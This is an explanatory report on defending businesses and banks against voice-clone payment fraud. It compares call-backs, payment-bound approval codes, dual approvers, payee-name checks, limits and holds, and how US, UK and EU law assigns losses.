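The most common defence of voice authentication now is that banks should use voice as one signal among several. Goldstein and Sattar describe banks that treat it as one layer of a larger process, alongside the customer's behaviour and the details of the transaction. NIST's rules partly allow this. A service may use signs of possible fraud, such as an unexpected location, to lower its risk, but those signs cannot replace an authentication factor.

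Whether a layered system is safer depends on which checks a voice match lets the caller skip. Suppose again that thieves get the password in 5% of attempts, that they all have voice clones that pass 56% of the time, and that they defeat a check on the customer's device 1% of the time.

| What the bank asks for after the password | Accounts lost per million attempts |
|---|---|
| Device check | 500 |
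| Device check and voice match | 280 |
| Device check or voice match, whichever the caller passes | about 28,200 |

Requiring a voice match in addition to the device check cuts losses by almost half, which is worthwhile if it costs little, but accepting a voice match instead of the device check multiplies them by 56. Both arrangements use the same two technologies, and a bank could describe either in a brochure as "voice plus device".

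Many of the advantages that banks and suppliers advertise, such as shorter calls and no need to remember a PIN, come from letting a voice match replace another check (the last row). The security that defenders claim for layered systems depends on the match replacing nothing (the row above), so a bank cannot claim both benefits for the same call. Asking for more proof after a mismatch is easier to defend because it never helps a clone get in, although it will trouble some genuine customers.

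Few banks have publicly given up voiceprints, and the clearest withdrawals have come from suppliers such as Amazon.

Banks have been more willing to limit what a voice match allows a caller to do. Wells Fargo always required another check, and Schwab still required a PIN for riskier transactions. A bank with limits like these can keep using voiceprints, and a cloned voice that passes the check will expose little more than the customer's balance, provided that the next agent on the call does not treat the caller as already verified.

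## Checks that do not depend on recognising a voice

A company that stops treating a familiar voice as approval still has to confirm who is requesting a payment, exactly what they agreed to and where the money will go. No single check confirms all three, and every check has a known weakness.

### Calling back

In a call-back, the clerk ends the call, looks up the requester's number in a record that existed before the request, and dials it. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud*, an advice page for business customers, recommends calling the executive's official number. A call-back defeats caller-ID spoofing because a fraudster who can display the executive's number normally can't answer calls made to it.

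A call-back proves only that whoever answers controls that number at that moment. An attacker can defeat it by getting the number on record changed to their own, and an email to the personnel department about a new mobile number, sent two weeks before the fraud, may be enough. NIST treats a change to a customer's registered phone number as the addition of a new authenticator, subject to the same controls. A company could do something similar by confirming every change on the old number and keeping payment staff from editing the list of numbers.

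Attackers can also take over the phone line without changing the number on record. In a SIM swap, they persuade or bribe someone at the mobile operator to move the victim's number to a SIM card they hold. They can sometimes talk the victim into switching on call forwarding, which has the same effect. The clerk then dials the correct number and hears a cloned voice. Accounts staff normally can't see that a number has recently moved, but for a large sum they can also ring a desk line or an assistant, or walk to the director's office.

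Clerks also make ordinary mistakes, such as redialling the last caller or using the phone number in the request email. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, recommend that staff log whom they called, on which number and with what result before they release the payment. U.S. Bank's advice allows a company email instead of the call, which is weaker because gangs sometimes read company email. NIST bars email for out-of-band authentication.

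Call-backs work less well when a bank rings its customers. Goldstein and Sattar cite surveys in which about 85% of consumers no longer answer unknown numbers, and a customer who does answer can't tell the bank from an impostor. Customers are safer ringing the number printed on their card.

### A code that fits one payment

A bank can ask the customer to approve a payment in an app instead of in a conversation. OneSpan, which sells software for this, describes the usual steps on its page *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*. The bank sends a notification, and the app shows the customer the payment. The customer unlocks the app with a fingerprint or face, and the phone calculates a code from the payment data and sends it to the bank.

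The code depends on a secret key in the phone as well as on the payment:

code = F(secret key, amount, payee's account, payment number)

The customer's device computes a code from a secret key and the payment details, using a function whose output changes unpredictably when any input changes. Working backwards from the code to the key is impractical. The bank has a copy of the key and does the same calculation on the payment it is about to send. If the codes match, the customer's device approved that payment. In other designs, the phone signs with a private key and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key, so a thief who copies the bank's records still can't sign anything.

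Suppose a customer's phone signs a message approving payment 10377, which sends EUR 2,000,000.00 to an account ending 4821. If a criminal changes the account to one ending 9150 after the approval, the bank's check fails. The payment number prevents anyone from using the same approval twice. But a recording of a customer saying "yes" could be used with any payment.

Transaction binding prevents attacks such as Barclaycard's example, in which a fraudster changes a £100 payment to £1,000 and redirects it to someone else.

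A small code device or card reader with its own screen does the same job without a phone. The separate screen matters because malicious software on a computer could show the customer one payment while sending another. Many security keys that plug into a computer have no screen, so the customer has to trust what the computer displays, even if the key signs the payment data.

EU law calls transaction binding "dynamic linking". Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the EU's technical standards, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, the bank must accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The European Commission justified the rule by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments and did not prescribe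 a technology. Britain has kept almost the same wording in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

Codes sent by text message do not easily meet the rule, because the bank must protect the amount, the payee and the code throughout, and the text-message standard does not do this. The European Banking Authority said in *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* that banks could still use text messages to show possession of a phone. It required them to take "all necessary security measures" if the text contained the code or the payment details, but did not explain how.

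The protection is also weaker for batches. When a company approves 200 payments together, the code has to be specific to the total and the list of payees. A clerk who sees only the total may not notice that one of the payees is new, and the wording does not clearly prevent someone from shifting money between payees already on the list.

Some large transfers fall outside the rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets banks exempt secure corporate payment processes if supervisors are satisfied that the process is at least as safe. The agreed text of the new Payment Services Regulation, circulated by the Council of the EU, keeps dynamic linking for orders placed remotely but exempts mail and telephone orders from strong customer authentication, provided the bank makes checks that allow some form of authentication. A company's treasurer therefore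 has to ask the bank exactly what data is signed when a payment is approved.

People can also approve a request without reading it. NIST no longer accepts log-in approvals in which the user only compares two numbers and taps, because attackers send repeated requests until someone approves one to make them stop. People could approve a fraudulent payment in the same way, even with the amount and payee on the screen.

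### Two approvers who hear the same story

U.S. Bank advises companies to arrange payments so that no single person can request, approve and execute a transfer. This works well against a dishonest employee or a thief with one person's password.

Requiring two approvers works badly when both take the word of the same senior person, as happened at Fideuram. Suppose a skilled caller has a 30% chance of fooling any one approver. If two approvers investigate separately, the caller fools both about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second approves whatever the first vouches for, the rate stays at 30%.

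A second approver is useful only if they have evidence that did not come from the first. They can ring the requester themselves, ask for the contract, or ask the legal department whether the acquisition exists. They also need to know that nobody will punish them for delaying a chairman's request. Jagtiani and colleagues recommend drills with synthetic voices to test whether staff still follow the call-back and approval rules when a senior executive seems to be asking.

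### The name on the account

Banks route transfers by account number. Under the agreed EU text, as under current law, a bank that sends the money to the account number it was given has executed the payment correctly, even if the customer meant the money for someone else. Fraudsters exploit this by supplying their own account number with a trusted company's name.

A payee-name check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the account and warns the payer if they differ. Euro-area banks have had to offer it for euro transfers since October 2025. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the Bank of Portugal's service ran the check on 404 million payments in its first year. The new regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers, and banks would have to refund any payment misdirected because they failed to apply it.

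When a name check finds a match, the account belongs to the named payee, but the payee may still be dishonest and the company may not owe it anything. At Fideuram the money went to companies, and the check would presumably have found a match if the payment instructions gave their real names. A fraudster whose cover story is an acquisition does not need to lie about the name, because the victim expects an unfamiliar one.

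### Limits, holds and recalls

Payment limits cap the loss if every other check fails. The agreed EU text would let customers set a maximum per payment or per period, which the bank could not change by itself. By default, a limit increase made remotely would take effect after four hours, and the same delay would apply to activating a banking app remotely. Customers could shorten the delay or opt out, but that change would also be delayed, so a fraudster on the phone could not immediately talk a victim out of the protection.

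A bank can also hold a payment that looks suspicious. Under the new regulation, a bank that suspended an ordinary transfer would have to contact the payer and explain the risk in terms they could understand. It could generally hold the transfer only until the end of the next business day, when the money is due at the other bank. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold payments for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

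Instant transfers have to reach the payee within ten seconds, which leaves almost no time to question the payer. The EU text therefore drops the duty to contact the payer, and the bank decides using its monitoring software and any other information it has. Companies can avoid the problem by not allowing instant transfers to new payees.

A payer normally can't revoke a payment order after the bank receives it, and a recall depends on money still being in the receiving account. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which only 22% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023. A day can matter a great deal; Fideuram, for example, recovered in full only its most recent transfers.

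### A phoned request for €2 million

Suppose a payments clerk takes a call late on a Friday from someone who sounds like the finance director. The caller asks the clerk to send €2 million immediately to a new payee as a deposit on a warehouse.

If the company relies on the voice alone, the clerk recognises the director's voice, enters the payment and sends it. The attacker needs a phone line, a clone of that voice and an account to receive the money. Only the clerk's suspicion could stop the payment, and most listeners are poor at detecting clones.

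In a call-back, the clerk hangs up and rings the director on the number in the company's own list. The attacker also has to control that number, either by changing the list beforehand or by taking over the line. Otherwise the real director answers and the fraud fails. The attacker's best remaining move is probably to talk the clerk out of calling, for example by saying the director is about to board a plane.

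In the signed version, the clerk can only prepare the payment. The bank sends the amount, payee and account number to the director's own device and to the treasurer's, and pays only if both sign. A voice on the phone can't approve the payment, so an attacker imitating the director would still need both devices and whatever unlocks them to forge the approval.

| Set-up | What the attacker must control | Who could still let the payment through |
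|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | A phone line and a convincing clone | The clerk |
| Voice with call-back | Also the director's number, in the company's list or at the phone company | A clerk who skips the call |
| Signed approval with a second approver | The director's device and the treasurer's, with the means to unlock them | The director and treasurer, if both believe a false story |

If a caller posing as the director persuades both the clerk and the treasurer to sign a fraudulent payment, the bank receives two genuine signatures and the attacker needs no device. To prevent this, the person whose authority the caller claims has to be one of the signers, or one of the signers has to call that person back.

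### Time to find out the truth

Even the best signed set-up proves only that the director and the treasurer approved this payment. Someone posing as the chief executive might have deceived the director, who would then request the payment in good faith. The signatures would be valid, the payee's name could match, and a call-back to the director would confirm the request.

The remaining defence is for a bank or treasurer to ask what the payment is for, how the account details arrived, and whether anyone has asked for secrecy. Fraudsters prepare victims for these questions, as when a caller told Sharon Brightwell not to tell her bank why she was withdrawing cash. Delaying a payment also helps, because the real person may turn up in the meantime, as Brightwell's daughter did before the second payment.

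Jagtiani and colleagues argue for delay in a paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, though the views are their own. They think speed is now a bigger weakness than inaccurate detection. Frauds that used to take two or three days can finish in under 90 minutes, they write, and some impersonators of executives get the money within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They want banks to use software to notice uncertainty early, slow down risky payments and give a person time to decide. They also want banks to treat disagreement between detection models as a reason to pause.

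One recommendation is a dashboard that turns yellow or red for an unusual amount, a new payee or a sudden rise in payments. Staff would then have to ring the requester on a number already on file, which adds about three minutes. The call would be compulsory for any payment over $500,000, and a change to the payee's details would also need a second approval.

The paper's evidence that delay reduces losses is thin. Its results from a regional bank are hypothetical. It also cites falls of 2% in British losses to authorised push payment fraud and 20% in cases in 2024, after banks invested in monitoring and intervention. Many other things changed that year, and the improvement did not last. UK Finance put these losses at more than £576 million in 2025, against just over £450 million in 2024, a rise of more than a quarter if it compiled the totals in the same way. Cases rose again too. The paper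 also gives the loss in the Hong Kong video-meeting fraud as $3.2 million, although the headline in its footnote has the correct figure of $25 million.

Other evidence comes from individual cases and experiments. In the vishing experiment by Figueiredo's team, many of the people who kept the secret did so by putting the caller off, as a clerk following a call-back rule would. None of this evidence shows how much money a given check saves, but the simplest checks cost so little that the argument for them does not need a precise figure.

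### What the checks cost, and who can use them

If a company flags 40 payments a week and each call-back takes three minutes, the calls take two hours a week, or about €5,200 a year at €50 an hour. Preventing one €2 million fraud every 385 years would cover that. This excludes the cost of delaying genuine payments. Jagtiani and colleagues expect some large payments that used to clear in a few minutes to take 15 to 20 minutes, and fraud departments to cost 10–15% more in the first six to twelve months after a bank adopts AI monitoring. They also warn that business units will want exceptions and that executives will ask why genuine payments are being flagged. A fraudster posing as an executive can apply the same pressure.

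App approval excludes people who have no smartphone or can't use one. The agreed EU text would require banks to offer every customer at least one free method suited to their situation, and to provide help on request. A bank could not require a smartphone for approval unless the customer had agreed to an app-only service. But it would not have to supply the device, so a customer might still have to buy a code reader.

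A code reader with a small screen is little use to someone with poor sight, who may need a device that reads the amount and payee aloud. An automated call to a landline can also do this. If a customer can use none of these, a low transfer limit and a long delay for new payees may protect them better than another code would.

### Who pays after a deceived approval

The law generally distinguishes payments the customer never approved from payments the customer was deceived into approving. If a thief clones a customer's voice to get past the bank, the payment falls into the first group. If a clerk makes a payment because a director's cloned voice asked for it, the payment falls into the second, and the customer usually has a much weaker claim.

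In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most business wire transfers. If a thief sends a payment order in a company's name, the bank can still charge the company, provided the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable based on the size and pattern of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. The company can avoid the loss if it proves that the thief did not get access through its staff or from a source it controlled.

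In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), an appeals court found the bank's security procedure unreasonable, partly because it asked security questions on nearly every payment, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), another appeals court decision, the customer had turned down the bank's offer of two-person approval and had to bear a $440,000 loss.

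Amendments to the code in 2022 added sounds and biometrics to the list of things a security procedure may use, which already included call-backs. A voiceprint can therefore count as a security procedure in states that have adopted the amendments, though a court could still find it unreasonable. These rules do not help the company in the warehouse example, because its own clerk sent the money and the bank received an authorised order. American consumers are in much the same position when a lie leads them to send a transfer themselves, because the federal refund rules cover only unauthorised transfers.

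Britain has gone furthest in making banks reimburse fraud victims. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to repay consumers, very small businesses and small charities tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the sender's bank normally pays within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules cover a transfer to a fraudster who cloned a relative's voice, but not cash handed to a courier, a payment abroad or a fraud against a large company.

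In the EU, customers can currently count on a refund only for payments they did not authorise. The bank must pay by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish customer who had entered her bank details on a fake website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that the bank had to refund her first and could then try to recover the money by proving the negligence.

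The new regulation would partly reverse this. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund and investigate for up to 15 business days. But it would have to ask the customer for their account of events, and a valid strong authentication alone would not necessarily prove that the customer had approved the payment.

The regulation would also require banks to refund some payments that consumers had approved. If a fraudster posed as the consumer's bank, using a number or address that appeared to be the bank's, the bank would have to refund the full amount, provided the consumer told it promptly and reported the fraud to the police. Parliament's 2024 wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), also covered callers posing as any other relevant public or private body. Parliament's economic committee approved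 the narrower text on 1 December 2026, and The Portugal Brief reports that the final vote is due on 14 December.

The table shows who would usually bear the loss if the victim sent a domestic bank transfer.

| Victim | United States | Britain | EU now | EU under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deceived by a caller posing as their bank | Consumer | Banks, up to £85,000 | Consumer | Consumer's bank |
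| Consumer deceived by a cloned relative | Consumer | Banks, up to £85,000 | Consumer | Consumer |
| Large company deceived by a cloned executive | Company | Company | Company | Company |

Companies in the EU may gain a new route to compensation. A receiving bank with "clear and incontrovertible" reasons to suspect that an incoming payment is fraudulent would have to return the money, and if it did not, the payer would not bear the loss. The rule protects any "payer", not only consumers, so companies could presumably rely on it. The bank would have to prove that it had followed the rule. A €2 million payment into a newly opened account might raise suspicion, but under the regulation an unusual payment is not enough reason by itself to suspect fraud.
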